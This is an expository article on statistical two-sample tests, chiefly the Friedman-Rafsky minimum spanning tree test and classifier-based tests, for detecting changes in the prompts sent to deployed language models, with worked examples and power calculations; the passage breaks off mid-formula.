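# Friedman-Rafsky and classifier two-sample tests for detecting changes in the inputs to deployed language models

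## What it means to test whether a model's inputs have changed

A chatbot's operator compares last month's prompts, the messages that users typed to the underlying large language model, with this week's to find out whether their source has changed. New customers may have arrived, or somebody may have connected a script that sends thousands of near-identical requests. The two sets of prompts will differ even if the source is unchanged, because no two weeks bring the same messages, so the operator has to decide whether they differ by more than chance would produce. Statisticians call this the two-sample problem, and a procedure for settling it a two-sample test. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) gives an older use from biology, checking whether two laboratories' measurements of the same tissue type are similar enough to analyse together.

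The Friedman-Rafsky test, published in 1979, joins the observations from two sets into the tree with the smallest total length and counts the links between observations from different sets. A classifier two-sample test trains a classifier to tell the two sets apart and checks whether it does better than guessing. Both tests assume little about the form of the data, so they are candidates for text.

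Testing whether a model's inputs have changed means examining the prompts as a collection, not one at a time. Every prompt this week may look ordinary even though the share of programming questions has doubled. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* applies the same idea to attacks. Most safety filters inspect prompts individually, whereas a two-sample test compares benign traffic with a batch of incoming prompts, of which only a small fraction may be attacks.

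Microsoft already makes a similar comparison. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes ProxyDrift, which monitors an assistant in a productivity suite with hundreds of millions of users. Privacy rules prevent analysts from seeing the raw messages, so they receive only 21 descriptors of each interaction, such as the user's intent and the expected output format. ProxyDrift gives a score from 0 to 1 for how closely live traffic matches the company's offline evaluation set, then divides that range into equal thirds, graded bad, average and good. The operator can't tell from these grades how often an unchanged source would get a poor one, which is the probability a statistical test provides.

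### Windows, errors and p-values

The earlier prompts form the reference window and the newer ones form the current window. A window can also hold logs of tool use, which record the outside programs a model called and the arguments it passed. P is the distribution that produced the reference window, and Q is the distribution that produced the current window. The null hypothesis is that P = Q. A test computes a single number, the test statistic, from the two windows and rejects the null hypothesis when that number passes a threshold.

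A test can fire when nothing has changed, or fail to fire when P and Q differ. The nominal level, often 5%, is the false-alarm probability the designer aims for. The realised false-alarm rate is how often the test actually fires when there is no change of the kind sought. Calibration means both the agreement between these two rates and the procedure that sets the threshold to achieve it. Power is the probability that the test fires when P and Q differ in a stated way. Power depends on the change, so calling a test "powerful" means little unless the change is specified.

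Most tests report a p-value. *Advanced Tutorial* (Li, Berisha and Dasarathy, 2025) defines it as the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The test flags a change when the p-value is at or below the nominal level. A p-value of 0.03 does not mean there is a 3% chance that the source is unchanged, and it does not measure the size of the change. A test is consistent if its power against any fixed difference approaches 1 as the windows grow, so with enough prompts a consistent test will flag differences too small to matter.

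With windows of a fixed size, by contrast, no test can have good power against every change. Gretton and colleagues show this by drawing m² observations from P, or a million prompts for a window of m = 1,000, and defining Q as the distribution that picks at random from that fixed list. P and Q differ because Q can never produce a prompt outside the list. But a window of 1,000 draws from Q has about a 60% chance of containing no repeats, and it then looks exactly like 1,000 fresh draws from P. An operator therefore has to ask which changes a test can detect and how many prompts it needs.

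### How shuffling the labels gives a p-value

Computing a p-value requires knowing how the statistic varies when the inputs haven't changed, and nobody has a formula for that for user prompts. A permutation test estimates this variation by repeatedly shuffling the window labels and recomputing the statistic.

Take three prompts from each window and count their words. The reference prompts have 9, 12 and 15 words, and the current ones 22, 30 and 41. As the statistic, take the mean length in the current window minus the mean length in the reference window, which is 31 − 12 = 19. Now suppose the labels carry no information. Any three of the six prompts could then have been the "current" ones, and there are 20 ways to choose three from six. The operator computes the statistic for all 20:

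| Prompts labelled "current" | Statistic |
|---|---|
| 22, 30, 41 (the actual labelling) | 19.0 |
| 15, 30, 41 | 14.3 |
| 12, 30, 41 | 12.3 |
| 9, 30, 41 | 10.3 |
| ... 15 further labellings ... | ... |
| 9, 12, 15 | −19.0 |

Only one of the 20 labellings gives a difference as large as 19, so the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. If the shortest current prompt had been 14 words long instead of 22, swapping its label with that of the 15-word reference prompt would have given a larger difference than the actual labelling, and the p-value would have been 2/20.

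The example tests only for longer prompts. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) uses the absolute difference in means, which also detects shorter ones. With the absolute difference, the mirror-image labelling at the bottom of the table ties with the real one, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/20. That version of the test can therefore never reject at the 5% level with three prompts against three.

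Real windows have far too many labellings to list: two windows of 1,000 prompts allow about 2 × 10⁶⁰⁰. The operator samples M random shuffles and computes

p = (1 + number of shuffles with a statistic at least as large as the real one) / (1 + M).

The added 1 counts the actual labelling. Without it, the p-value could be zero, which no finite number of shuffles can justify. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001.

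The method works because, under the null hypothesis and given the six pooled prompts, all 20 labellings are equally likely. *The Earth Moves, But So Does the Bias* (2026) spells out this step for samples of any size. The real labelling therefore has at most a 5% chance of landing in the top 5%. This holds for any statistic, but the choice of statistic determines the test's power. For example, a test that counted the letter q in each prompt would hold its nominal level as well as any other, but would be nearly useless for detecting changes.

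The argument does depend on exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the window labels leaves the joint distribution of the data unchanged. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that random draws without replacement from a fixed set are too. An experimenter can therefore always create a case where the null hypothesis is true by splitting one log at random.

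Two windows cut from a log in time order are not guaranteed to be exchangeable, even if the long-run mix of prompts never changes. Suppose that each day a different user pastes in fifty variants of one request. Each window then holds its own clusters of near-copies. Shuffling scatters these clusters across both windows, so the real labelling looks unusual compared with the shuffled ones although no lasting change has occurred. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, considers exchangeability hard to justify for deployed language models, partly because users adapt to earlier responses. *DOMIC* (2026) shows that a permutation test can refute exchangeability but that no procedure can certify it from a single record, such as the operator's log.

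### Inputs, right answers and the model

A test on prompts can detect only changes in the inputs. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) distinguish covariate shift from concept drift. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs x changes while the relation between an input and its correct output y, written p(y | x), stays the same. In concept drift, p(y | x) changes while the distribution of inputs does not. They discuss clinical prediction rather than language models, but the distinction applies to both. For example, users may ask who holds a certain office at the same rate and in the same words before and after an election. The correct answer changes, but a test on the prompts would not detect this because the prompts are the same.

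The model may also change while users behave as before, for instance when a provider releases a new version. To detect this, an operator compares the model's outputs on a fixed set of prompts over time, rather than comparing incoming prompts. Xie adds that drift can also occur in the retrieval system, the tools and the refusal policy. These changes can still affect the prompts indirectly. If a new version refuses more requests, users will rephrase them, and a test on the inputs may detect a change a week later that was caused by the model.

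A test for changed inputs does not show whether the change is harmful. Dolin and colleagues treat harm as a separate question, with the null hypothesis that performance has fallen by no more than a tolerance τ. Testing that hypothesis requires correct answers from after deployment, which often arrive late or are expensive to obtain. Input tests are used mainly because they are cheaper, since they need no correct answers.

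A detected change in prompts is a reason to investigate, but its size is a poor guide to urgency because it can track the harm to performance only loosely. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) trained models on one set of logged prompts and tested them on prompts from a later period or a different group of users. They measured the shift with MAUVE, a similarity score on which lower values mean more change and random splits of the same data average 0.96. The score averaged 0.54 across time and 0.61 between user groups, so the shift between user groups was slightly smaller. But models tested on a new user group lost 87% of comparisons with a model trained on that group's own prompts, while models tested on a later period lost 44% of their comparisons. Part of that gap probably comes from the study's design, because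 both models in the comparisons over time had been trained on the same early months. Within the comparisons over time, larger shifts did come with more losses.

### From text to numbers

Word counts are a crude summary of a prompt. The usual alternative is an embedding, a list of commonly several hundred numbers that a model assigns to a text so that similar texts lie close together. Each prompt becomes a point in a space with that many dimensions, and each window becomes a cloud of points. Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026), in *ASK-NN*, compare such clouds to detect machine-written text and hallucinations. For hallucinations, the points are a language model's internal states.

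A test run on embeddings can find only differences that the embedding preserves. If an embedding places polite and curt requests at the same point, no amount of data will reveal that users have become curt. ProxyDrift's descriptors have the same limit, though it is easier to see, because a new topic that fits no existing category can be counted under an old one and go unnoticed. Seegmiller and Preum found that different measures gave quite different results on the same set of prompts. MAUVE, which works on embeddings, showed a clear shift, while perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, stayed close to its value for random splits. They suspect that the model had been pretrained on so much data that few of the texts were hard for it to predict.

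A poor embedding reduces the test's power but does not by itself cause false alarms, because if P = Q, the embedded points also share one distribution. This holds only if the same embedding model processes both windows. If an operator upgrades the embedding model between windows, the test will detect the upgrade even if the inputs have not changed.

Hundreds of dimensions also rule out the most familiar tests. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, for example, compares the share of each sample at or below every value and reports the largest gap. This requires ordering values from low to high, and points in many dimensions have no natural order. If we test each of 384 coordinates separately at a 5% level, about 19 will give false alarms on average when the source hasn't changed. Correcting for this lowers the p-value threshold for each coordinate to about 0.0001. Separate tests also miss changes in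 how coordinates combine. Suppose formal users ask for slides and an equal number of informal users ask for documents. If the two groups swap requests, the totals for formality and format stay the same.

Dividing the space into cells and comparing counts works no better. Cutting each of 384 axes once produces more than 10¹¹⁵ cells, nearly all of them empty. Gretton and colleagues left a test of this type out of their high-dimensional experiments because too few points fell in each cell. Tests for such data instead use distances or similarities between pairs of points, or a trained classifier.

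That removes the need for cells, but high dimension still causes some difficulties. Dolin and colleagues list low power in high dimension as an open problem, and *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) is about the loss of power in kernel and distance tests. But Gretton and colleagues saw performance improve with dimension in one of their simulations. The effect of dimension depends largely on whether adding coordinates increases the difference between the windows or dilutes it.

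### Maximum mean discrepancy

Much of the direct evidence on prompts comes from a test of neither main family, the maximum mean discrepancy or MMD. It starts from a kernel k(x, y), a function that scores the similarity of two points, for example one that falls smoothly from 1 towards 0 as they move apart. With X and X′ drawn independently from P, and Y and Y′ from Q, the formula that Gretton and colleagues give is

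MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2 E[k(X, Y)],

where E stands for the average. This is the average similarity within each distribution minus twice the average similarity between them, and it is zero when P = Q. To estimate it, one averages k over the pairs of prompts in the two windows, which may differ in size. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) notes that the MMD can also be zero for two different distributions unless the kernel is of a type called characteristic. The common Gaussian kernel is characteristic. A polynomial kernel of degree two is not, and cannot separate distributions that share a mean and variance but differ in how heavy their tails are. Shuffling the window labels supplies a threshold for the MMD as it does for any other statistic.

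### What can count as evidence

Proofs can only partly establish whether any of these tests works on a deployed model's inputs, because theorems guarantee calibration or consistency under stated assumptions, usually that observations are independent and often that windows grow without limit. Simulations draw data from known formulas, so the experimenter can measure the actual false-alarm rate and the power, but the data are much tidier than text. Constructed shifts are closer to deployment conditions. An experimenter mixes a known fraction of prompts from another source into a real collection and records how often the test signals a change. The texts are real and the experimenter knows what changed, but only because the experimenter chose the change, which is often a conspicuous one.

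Observed traffic contains the changes that users actually produce, but it has no labels showing when the source changed. An alarm therefore shows that the test found a difference between the windows, not that the source changed in any lasting way. Operators can also run the test on past logs from periods in which they know of no relevant change, and count the alarms. Only these replays measure false alarms under real patterns of use, and they are only as reliable as the operator's belief that nothing relevant changed. Evidence from live systems is scarce in this field. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, found 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool, of which 45 offer no formal evaluation and nine offer an evaluation in live production.

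## The Friedman-Rafsky test and what theory says it can detect

### From runs on a line to a tree

The Friedman-Rafsky test extends the Wald-Wolfowitz runs test of 1940, which applies to single numbers. In the runs test, an operator sorts the pooled values from both windows and lists their window labels in that order. A run is an unbroken stretch of one label. When both windows come from the same distribution, the labels mix and form many runs. There are fewer runs when the distributions differ, because values from the same window bunch together.

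In the permutation example, the six prompt lengths in sorted order are 9, 12, 15, 22, 30 and 41 words. The first three are from reference prompts and the last three from current prompts, which makes two runs, the fewest possible. Of the 20 possible labellings, only this one and its reverse have two runs, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. The runs test can also detect differences that don't change the mean. For example, if the current prompts were all either very short or very long, the two samples could have the same mean length and still form few runs.

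Embeddings can't be sorted, so the runs test does not apply to them directly. *A new graph-based two-sample test for multivariate and object data* (Chen and Friedman, 2013) describes a 1960 attempt at a multivariate test that drew spheres around the points of one sample and counted the spheres that contained no points from the other. But the test's threshold depended on the unknown distribution of the data. *Multivariate Generalizations of the Wald-Wolfowitz and Smirnov Two-Sample Tests* (Friedman and Rafsky, 1979) introduced the first practical test for any number of dimensions.

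Friedman and Rafsky treat a sorted list as a chain that links each value to the next. The number of runs is one more than the number of links that join values from different windows. This chain is also the shortest set of links that connects all the values. Such a set, called a minimum spanning tree (MST), exists in any number of dimensions. Links between values from different windows are called between-sample edges, and the test signals a change when the tree has too few of them.

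With m reference prompts, n current prompts and N = m + n in total, the test has four steps:

1. Compute the distance between every pair of embeddings in the pooled windows.
2. Go through the pairs from closest to farthest. Link each pair unless earlier links already connect it by some route, since a further link would close a loop. Stop after N − 1 links.
3. Count the between-sample edges. Call this number R.
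4. Shuffle the window labels many times, recount R each time and compute the p-value as before, except that small counts are now the extreme ones.

The tree depends only on where the points lie, so the operator builds it once and reuses it for every shuffle. Step 2 uses only the ranking of the distances, so cosine similarity and straight-line (Euclidean) distance give the same tree for embeddings scaled to unit length. Chen and Friedman note that any measure of dissimilarity works, so the test can also run on objects that are not lists of numbers.

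### Eight prompts by hand

Suppose an embedding had only two coordinates. Four reference prompts lie at A (0, 0), B (1, 0), C (2, 1) and D (0, 2), and four current prompts at E (4, 2), F (6, 4), G (6, 7) and H (9, 5). Step 2 adds seven links in this order:

| Link | Length | Windows joined |
|---|---|---|
| A–B | 1.00 | reference, reference |
| B–C | 1.41 | reference, reference |
| A–D | 2.00 | reference, reference |
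| C–E | 2.24 | reference, current |
| E–F | 2.83 | current, current |
| F–G | 3.00 | current, current |
| F–H | 3.16 | current, current |

The pairs A–C, B–D and C–D are also 2.24 apart, but earlier links already connect their points, so the procedure skips them. Only C–E joins the two windows, so R = 1.

There are 70 ways to give four of the eight points the label "current". On this tree, 2 of them produce one between-sample edge, 6 produce two, 16 produce three, 22 produce four, 14 produce five and 10 produce six. The p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03. The result is fragile with so few points. If D and G exchanged labels, R would rise to 3 and the p-value to 24/70, or 0.34.

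### The count to expect when nothing has changed

Under random labelling, the two ends of any link carry different labels with probability 2mn / (N(N − 1)). The tree has N − 1 links, so the average of R is

E(R) = 2mn / N.

This gives 4 for the eight prompts and 1,000 for two windows of 1,000.

The spread of R depends also on the shape of the tree. Henze and Penrose (1999), in *On the Multivariate Runs Test*, quote the variance over all shuffles from the 1979 paper:

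Var(R) = [2mn / (N(N − 1))] × { (2mn − N)/N + [(C − N + 2) / ((N − 2)(N − 3))] × [N(N − 1) − 4mn + 2] },

where C is the number of pairs of links that share a point. In the example C = 7, because A, B, C and E each have two links, which make one pair apiece, and F has three links, which make three pairs. The formula gives a variance of 1.6, as does direct calculation from the 70 labellings.

Shared points matter because two links that meet at one prompt are not independent when the windows differ in size. Suppose the reference window has ten times as many prompts as the current one. A link then joins different windows about 17% of the time. Two independent links would both join different windows about 3% of the time, but two links that share a prompt do so about 8% of the time. This is because when the shared prompt comes from the smaller current window, each of its links probably leads to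 a reference prompt. Between-sample edges therefore come in clumps, which makes their total vary more.

This effect almost disappears when the windows are equal in size. Henze and Penrose show that the variance of R then approaches N/4 in any dimension, so for two windows of 1,000 prompts the standard deviation is about √500, or 22.4.

For large windows the operator can skip the shuffling. Under the null hypothesis, the standardised count

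W = (R − E(R)) / √Var(R)

approaches a standard normal distribution, and the p-value is the normal probability of a value below W. With 1,000 prompts in each window, a test at the 5% level fires when R falls 1.645 standard deviations below its mean, which is at 963 edges or fewer. With eight points the approximation is poor. It gives a p-value of 0.009 for the example above, where the exact value is 0.029.

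Henze and Penrose also proved that the limiting distribution under the null hypothesis depends only on the dimension of the data and the relative window sizes, so an operator needs no model of how users write. As with any permutation test, this relies on the prompts being exchangeable.

### What the count converges to

Friedman and Rafsky conjectured that their test would have power against differences of every kind. Henze and Penrose proved it twenty years later. Let f be the density of the reference distribution and g the density of the current one, and let p and q be the shares of the two windows in the pooled data. As both windows grow,

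R/N → 2pq ∫ f(x) g(x) / (p f(x) + q g(x)) dx.

The formula has a simple explanation. Near a point x, the proportion of pooled prompts that come from the reference window is

a(x) = p f(x) / (p f(x) + q g(x)).

In a large sample the links are short, so both ends of a link lie in nearly the same place and the same proportion a applies to both. The ends therefore carry different labels with probability 2a(1 − a). Averaging this probability over all the pooled prompts gives the integral.

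If f = g, then a equals p everywhere and the limit is 2pq, the null mean. If f and g differ, a is above p in some regions and below it in others, but its average over the pooled prompts is still p. Because 2a(1 − a) is concave, this variation in a lowers the limit. For example, with equal windows and no change, half the links join prompts from different windows. If half the pooled prompts lie where a = 0.3 and half where a = 0.7, the proportion falls to 42%.

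So any difference in density lowers the limit. The shortfall in R grows in proportion to N, while the standard deviation of R grows only in proportion to √N, so power approaches 1. This proves that the Friedman-Rafsky test is consistent. The proof requires independent observations from distributions that have densities, a condition that identical records violate, and a dimension that stays fixed as the windows grow.

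Although the test is consistent, it would need far more prompts than any real log contains to detect some changes. Chen and Friedman point out that when the data have many dimensions, the edge-count test can have little or no power against a change in spread. Other consistent tests can also do better with the same data. Zech and Aslan (2003), in *A New Test for the Multivariate Two-Sample Problem*, compared the Friedman-Rafsky test with an "energy" test, which treats the two samples as positive and negative electric charges and computes their total potential energy. They used 14 pairs of distributions in two dimensions and 14 in four, with 30, 50 or 100 points per sample. The energy test had more power in almost every case.

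A likely reason is that the Friedman-Rafsky test uses less information. The energy test, like the MMD, uses the distance between every pair of points. For 2,000 prompts, the Friedman-Rafsky tree keeps 1,999 of the 1,999,000 pairs, or one in a thousand, and the test counts only how many of those join prompts from different windows.

### Fifty new prompts in a thousand

The limit lets us estimate the test's power to detect a change that an operator might care about. For example, an operator might compare 1,000 reference prompts with 1,000 current ones, 50 of which are of a wholly new kind, such as the output of a script, and lie far from all the others in the embedding. The contamination fraction, the share of current prompts that come from the new source, is then 5%.

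Then g = 0.95f + 0.05h, where h is the density of the new prompts and does not overlap with f. Only the region where f is positive contributes to the integral, which equals 0.95 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.974. The expected count falls from 1,000 to about 974.

A direct count gives the same answer. The 50 new prompts form a branch attached to the rest of the tree by a single edge. The other 1,950 prompts come from one distribution, so they contribute 2 × 1,000 × 950 / 1,950 ≈ 974 between-sample edges on average.

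The shortfall of 26 edges is about 1.15 standard deviations, and the test rejects at the 5% level only when the shortfall reaches 1.645. A standard normal variable exceeds the difference of 0.50 with probability 0.31, so the test would miss the script about two times in three, even though the embedding separates it perfectly.

This calculation assumes a fixed dimension and large samples, and it uses the null standard deviation even for the changed data. Two thousand prompts may not be a large sample in several hundred dimensions. The direct count depends less on dimension, but it requires the new prompts to lie closer to one another than to ordinary prompts. Near-identical requests from a script would meet this condition, but a varied set of unusual requests might not, and its members could then attach to ordinary prompts one by one.

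Reaching 80% power would take about 105 new prompts in the 1,000, or windows of about 4,700 prompts each with the same 5% contamination. A longer reference window also helps. With 10,000 reference prompts and the same 1,000 current ones, the expected count is 1,818 under the null hypothesis and about 1,735 with the script present. The standard deviation is about 32, using the high-dimensional limit that Henze and Penrose give for the tree's branching, and power rises to roughly 0.83. Reference prompts are usually plentiful, so this improvement is easy to make.

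The test does much worse if the 50 extra prompts resemble existing ones. If half of all ordinary prompts are about programming and the new source sends 50 more of the same kind, the share of programming prompts in the current window rises from 50% to 52.5%. The limit then gives 999.4 between-sample edges instead of 1,000, and the standard deviation is 22. Power is about 0.05, no better than raising an alarm at random 5% of the time.

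An operator who compared the share of programming prompts in the two windows would detect this change with probability 0.30. For 80% power, the tree test needs that share to rise from 50% to about 73%, while the direct comparison needs a rise to only about 56%. The direct comparison has an advantage because the operator knows what to look for, but it would miss the script if the script's prompts were split evenly between programming and other subjects.

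### The smallest detectable difference

The weakness in the programming example is general. When two distributions overlap and differ by a small amount ε, the limit falls by an amount proportional to ε², so halving ε cuts this drop to a quarter. Statisticians study this by letting the difference shrink as the sample grows and asking how fast it can shrink before the test loses power.

If the form of the distribution is known, a good test can detect differences of order N^(−1/2). Bhattacharya (2015), in *A General Asymptotic Framework for Distribution-Free Graph-Based Two-Sample Tests*, proved that the Friedman-Rafsky test cannot do this for smoothly varying families of distributions. Its power against such differences falls to the nominal level as the windows grow. The proof uses the fact that, in a large sample, a point in the tree has two links on average wherever it lies. The number of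 links at a point therefore carries no first-order information about whether its region has become slightly more crowded.

A simulation in the same paper illustrates the loss. Bhattacharya drew 1,000 points from one normal distribution and 500 from another, with means that differed by 2/√N in each coordinate. In ten dimensions the Friedman-Rafsky test detected the difference in 6% of 100 runs. Hotelling's T² test, which compares means and is designed for normal data, detected it in 49%.

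Bhattacharya notes that the theorem extends to contamination, so the test also misses a new source whose share of the window shrinks like N^(−1/2), provided the source's density meets a mild condition. The condition excludes sources that put much of their probability where ordinary inputs are almost absent, such as the script in the first example. The theorem therefore covers the extra programming prompts but not the script, whose signal is proportional to ε instead of ε². The Friedman-Rafsky test is thus far better suited to finding new clusters than shifts in the balance of familiar topics.

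*Two-Sample Tests Based on Geometric Graphs* (Bhattacharya, 2015) shows how large a difference must be for a test based on the nearest-neighbour graph to detect it. This graph, a close relative of the MST, links each point to its K closest points. In up to eight dimensions, the threshold is N^(−1/4). Power is near 1 for differences much larger than this and near the nominal level for much smaller ones. Halving the smallest detectable difference therefore takes sixteen times as many prompts, compared with four times at a rate of N^(−1/2). Nobody has proved the same thresholds for the MST.

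From nine dimensions upwards, the threshold depends on the direction of the change and lies between N^(−1/2 + 2/d) and N^(−2/d), where d is the dimension. The shortfall proportional to ε² described above competes with a second effect, which arises because the densities curve over the small distance between neighbours. This curvature effect is proportional to ε multiplied by N^(−2/d). As N grows, the factor N^(−2/d) shrinks quickly enough in few dimensions to make the curvature effect negligible, but so slowly in many dimensions that the curvature effect dominates.

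If the curvature effect lowers the count, the test gains power and the threshold approaches N^(−1/2). If it raises the count, a test that rejects only when there are too few edges will miss the change, and its limiting power can be zero, below the nominal level. The effect cancels for some changes. Bhattacharya calculated that the threshold stays at N^(−1/4) in every dimension for a shift in the mean of a normal distribution centred at zero and truncated symmetrically.

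For an embedding with 384 coordinates, the two bounds are about N^(−0.495) and N^(−0.005). With N = 2,000 these equal roughly 0.02 and 0.96, so in the worst direction the theorem guarantees little more than consistency. The rates omit constants and hold as N grows with the dimension fixed, so they can't predict results for a particular log. But they do show that dimension alone does not determine whether the test works.

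### Using more than one tree

One remedy is to use more edges. After building the first tree, the operator builds a second from the pairs the first left unused, then a third, and counts the between-sample edges in all of them. The union of k such trees is called a k-MST, and the expected count is k times as large as for one tree. According to Chen and Friedman, the 1979 paper found that three trees usually gave more power than one.

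More recent simulations in *Limiting distributions of graph-based test statistics on sparse and dense graphs* (2021) compare 5 trees with 50 for samples of 100 points each. In the setting where the edge-count test was effective, 50 trees gave more power than 5. Fifty trees on 200 points contain 9,950 edges, half of all possible pairs. Adding trees must eventually stop helping, because a graph that connects every pair always has mn between-sample edges, whatever the labels.

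Kanekar (2025), in *Power properties of the two-sample test based on the nearest neighbors graph*, gives a theoretical reason for the improvement. The proof is again for nearest-neighbour graphs, but here the number of neighbours K grows with the sample size N as N^γ, for some γ below 1/4.

Above a critical dimension, the smaller of the two thresholds becomes N^(−1/2 + 2(1−γ)/d), which falls as γ increases. The larger becomes N^(−2(1−γ)/d), which rises slightly. Denser graphs therefore make changes easier to detect in the favourable directions and slightly harder to detect in the unfavourable ones, provided the test rejects only when too few edges join the two samples.

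Kanekar's solution is a two-sided test, which also rejects when there are too many between-sample edges. Above the critical dimension, 8(1 − γ) rounded down, this test attains the smaller threshold in every direction. The proof treats the sample sizes as random, and Kanekar expects the result to hold for fixed sizes but has not proved it. The proof also permits only modest density, since N^(1/4) is less than 7 for 2,000 prompts.

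Two-sided testing loses power when the change lowers the count. Splitting the 5% between the two tails moves the lower cut-off from 1.645 to 1.96 standard deviations below the mean. In the example with 50 new prompts and equal windows, power drops from 0.31 to 0.21. The one-sided test is the better choice for an operator who mainly expects new clusters, while one who has no particular change in mind has reason to prefer the two-sided test.

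Window sizes also matter for dense graphs. In the general framework, Bhattacharya found that letting K grow fast enough can restore some power against differences of order N^(−1/2), but the formula contains the factor p − q, which is zero when the windows are the same size.

### The cost of all pairwise distances

Building the tree takes time proportional to dN², because the straightforward method compares every pair of prompts across all d coordinates. For 2,000 prompts with 384 coordinates, that is about 770 million coordinate comparisons, which an ordinary computer completes in seconds. Pooling two windows of a million prompts each gives 2 × 10¹² pairs, a million times as many as 2,000 prompts give. Storing a four-byte number for each pair would take 8 terabytes, but an operator can recompute distances as needed instead.

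Once the tree is built, the test takes little further computation. Each shuffle requires only a pass over N − 1 links, and the normal approximation removes the need for shuffles. Kanekar contrasts this with the standard MMD test, whose statistic can have a distribution under the null hypothesis that depends on the unknown distribution of the data. The MMD test therefore usually needs a permutation test, which takes a lot of computation for large samples, although newer variants of the MMD also have a normal limit.

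An obvious way to reduce computation is to draw a random subsample from each window. This does not change the false-alarm rate if the prompts are exchangeable, but it reduces power, most of all against rare sources. Suppose a new and separable source sends 5,000 of a day's million prompts, or 0.5%. By the same calculation as before, a test on two full windows of a million would detect it with probability 0.97. A subsample of 1,000 contains about five of the new prompts, and power falls to 0.06.

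Subsampling also makes the test result depend on which inputs are drawn. At a power of 0.31, two operators who took separate subsamples from the same large logs would get different results about 43% of the time. Drawing repeatedly until one subsample triggers an alarm does not solve this, because each extra draw adds another chance of a false alarm.

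## Tests built on decision trees and other classifiers, and their theory

The Friedman-Rafsky test measures similarity by distances in the embedding and does not adjust this measure to the data. If users start writing longer prompts, but length has little effect on these distances, the links in the tree will hardly change. A classifier two-sample test instead learns from the data which differences separate the windows.

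Jerome Friedman, who had devised the 1979 test with Rafsky, proposed a classifier-based test in *On Multivariate Goodness-of-Fit and Two-Sample Testing* (2003), presented at a conference on statistics in physics. The method pools the two samples, labels each observation with the sample it came from, and trains a classifier to predict the label. The classifier gives each observation a score, which is higher the more the observation resembles members of the first sample. This reduces each prompt's several hundred coordinates to a single number, so a one-dimensional test such as Kolmogorov-Smirnov can compare the scores of the two windows.

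If the operator trains the classifier on some prompts and scores others, the usual thresholds for the one-dimensional test apply. They do not apply if the operator trains and scores on the same prompts, because the classifier has partly memorised their labels and will separate the windows even when nothing has changed. In that case the operator needs a permutation test that retrains the classifier after every shuffle of the labels. A test with 999 shuffles requires training 1,000 classifiers, whereas the Friedman-Rafsky test builds its tree only once.

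Friedman showed that the test is consistent if the one-dimensional test it uses is consistent and the classifier can learn any pattern given unlimited data, as decision trees and neural networks can. He added that this means little for real samples, where power depends heavily on the choice of classifier. Methods based on neighbours or kernels do well when the distributions differ in many variables, and decision trees do well when the distributions differ in only a few.

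### A small tree on readable features

A decision tree sorts prompts into groups by a series of yes-or-no questions, each about one feature. It is unrelated to a minimum spanning tree. *Multivariate Goodness of Fit Procedures for Unbinned Data* (Palombo, 2011) describes a version of Friedman's test that grows the tree with the Gini index, a measure of how mixed a group is. If a share a of a group comes from the current window, the group's Gini index is 2a(1 − a), which is 0.5 for an even mixture and 0 for a group from one window. The same expression appeared in the limit of the Friedman-Rafsky count, where a was the current window's share of the prompts near a point.

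Suppose an operator records the length, the language and the presence of code for 1,000 reference and 1,000 current prompts. A new customer has sent 120 of the current prompts, all of them long requests in English that contain code. The other 880 come from the same mix as before. The tree-growing procedure compares the possible first questions by the average Gini index of the two groups they produce:

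| Question | Reference prompts, yes | Current prompts, yes | Average Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 200 words? | 150 | 252 | 0.492 |
| Contains code? | 300 | 384 | 0.496 |
| In English? | 800 | 824 | 0.500 |

Length gives the lowest index, so it becomes the first question. In practice the procedure also tries every other cut-off for length. It then looks for the best question within each group, and the presence of code divides the long prompts further:

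| Final group | Reference | Current | Share current |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words or fewer | 850 | 748 | 47% |
| More than 200 words, no code | 90 | 79 | 47% |
| More than 200 words, with code | 60 | 173 | 74% |

The operator can see from this that long prompts with code have almost tripled, while the other two groups have each shrunk by about 12%. Friedman recommended decision trees for this reason. He regarded neural networks and kernel methods as black boxes that reveal little about how two samples differ.

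The tables use the same prompts that built the tree, and the best of many possible questions will always separate two windows slightly. The procedure Palombo describes therefore computes its p-value with a permutation test that grows a new tree after every shuffle.

Decision trees are less suited to embeddings, where a change in meaning usually affects many coordinates at once. Suppose the two windows form round clouds in 384 dimensions, with centres two standard deviations apart and the difference spread equally across the coordinates. A boundary halfway between the centres would classify 84% of prompts correctly. But each coordinate shifts by only 2/√384, or about 0.1 standard deviations, so a question about one coordinate classifies only 52% correctly. The tree needs many questions to approximate the slanted boundary, and each question divides the prompts, leaving fewer for the next. The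 questions are also hard to interpret, since few operators would know what "coordinate 217 is above 0.03" means.

### Accuracy on unseen prompts

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out a simple form of the test for windows of equal size:

1. Label every reference prompt 0 and every current prompt 1.
2. Shuffle the labelled prompts and divide them into a training set and a test set.
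3. Train a classifier on the training set.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test set.
5. Compute the probability of an accuracy at least this high if P = Q.

The last step does not require shuffling the labels. If P = Q, a prompt contains no information about its label, so each prediction is right with probability 1/2, however good the classifier is. The number of correct predictions among n test prompts therefore follows a binomial distribution. For large n, the accuracy is roughly normal with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n). With 1,000 test prompts, the standard deviation is 1.6 percentage points, and a test at the 5% level rejects P = Q when accuracy exceeds about 52.6%.

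If the classifier's true accuracy is 1/2 + ε, the power is approximately

Φ( (ε√n − z/2) / √(1/4 − ε²) ),

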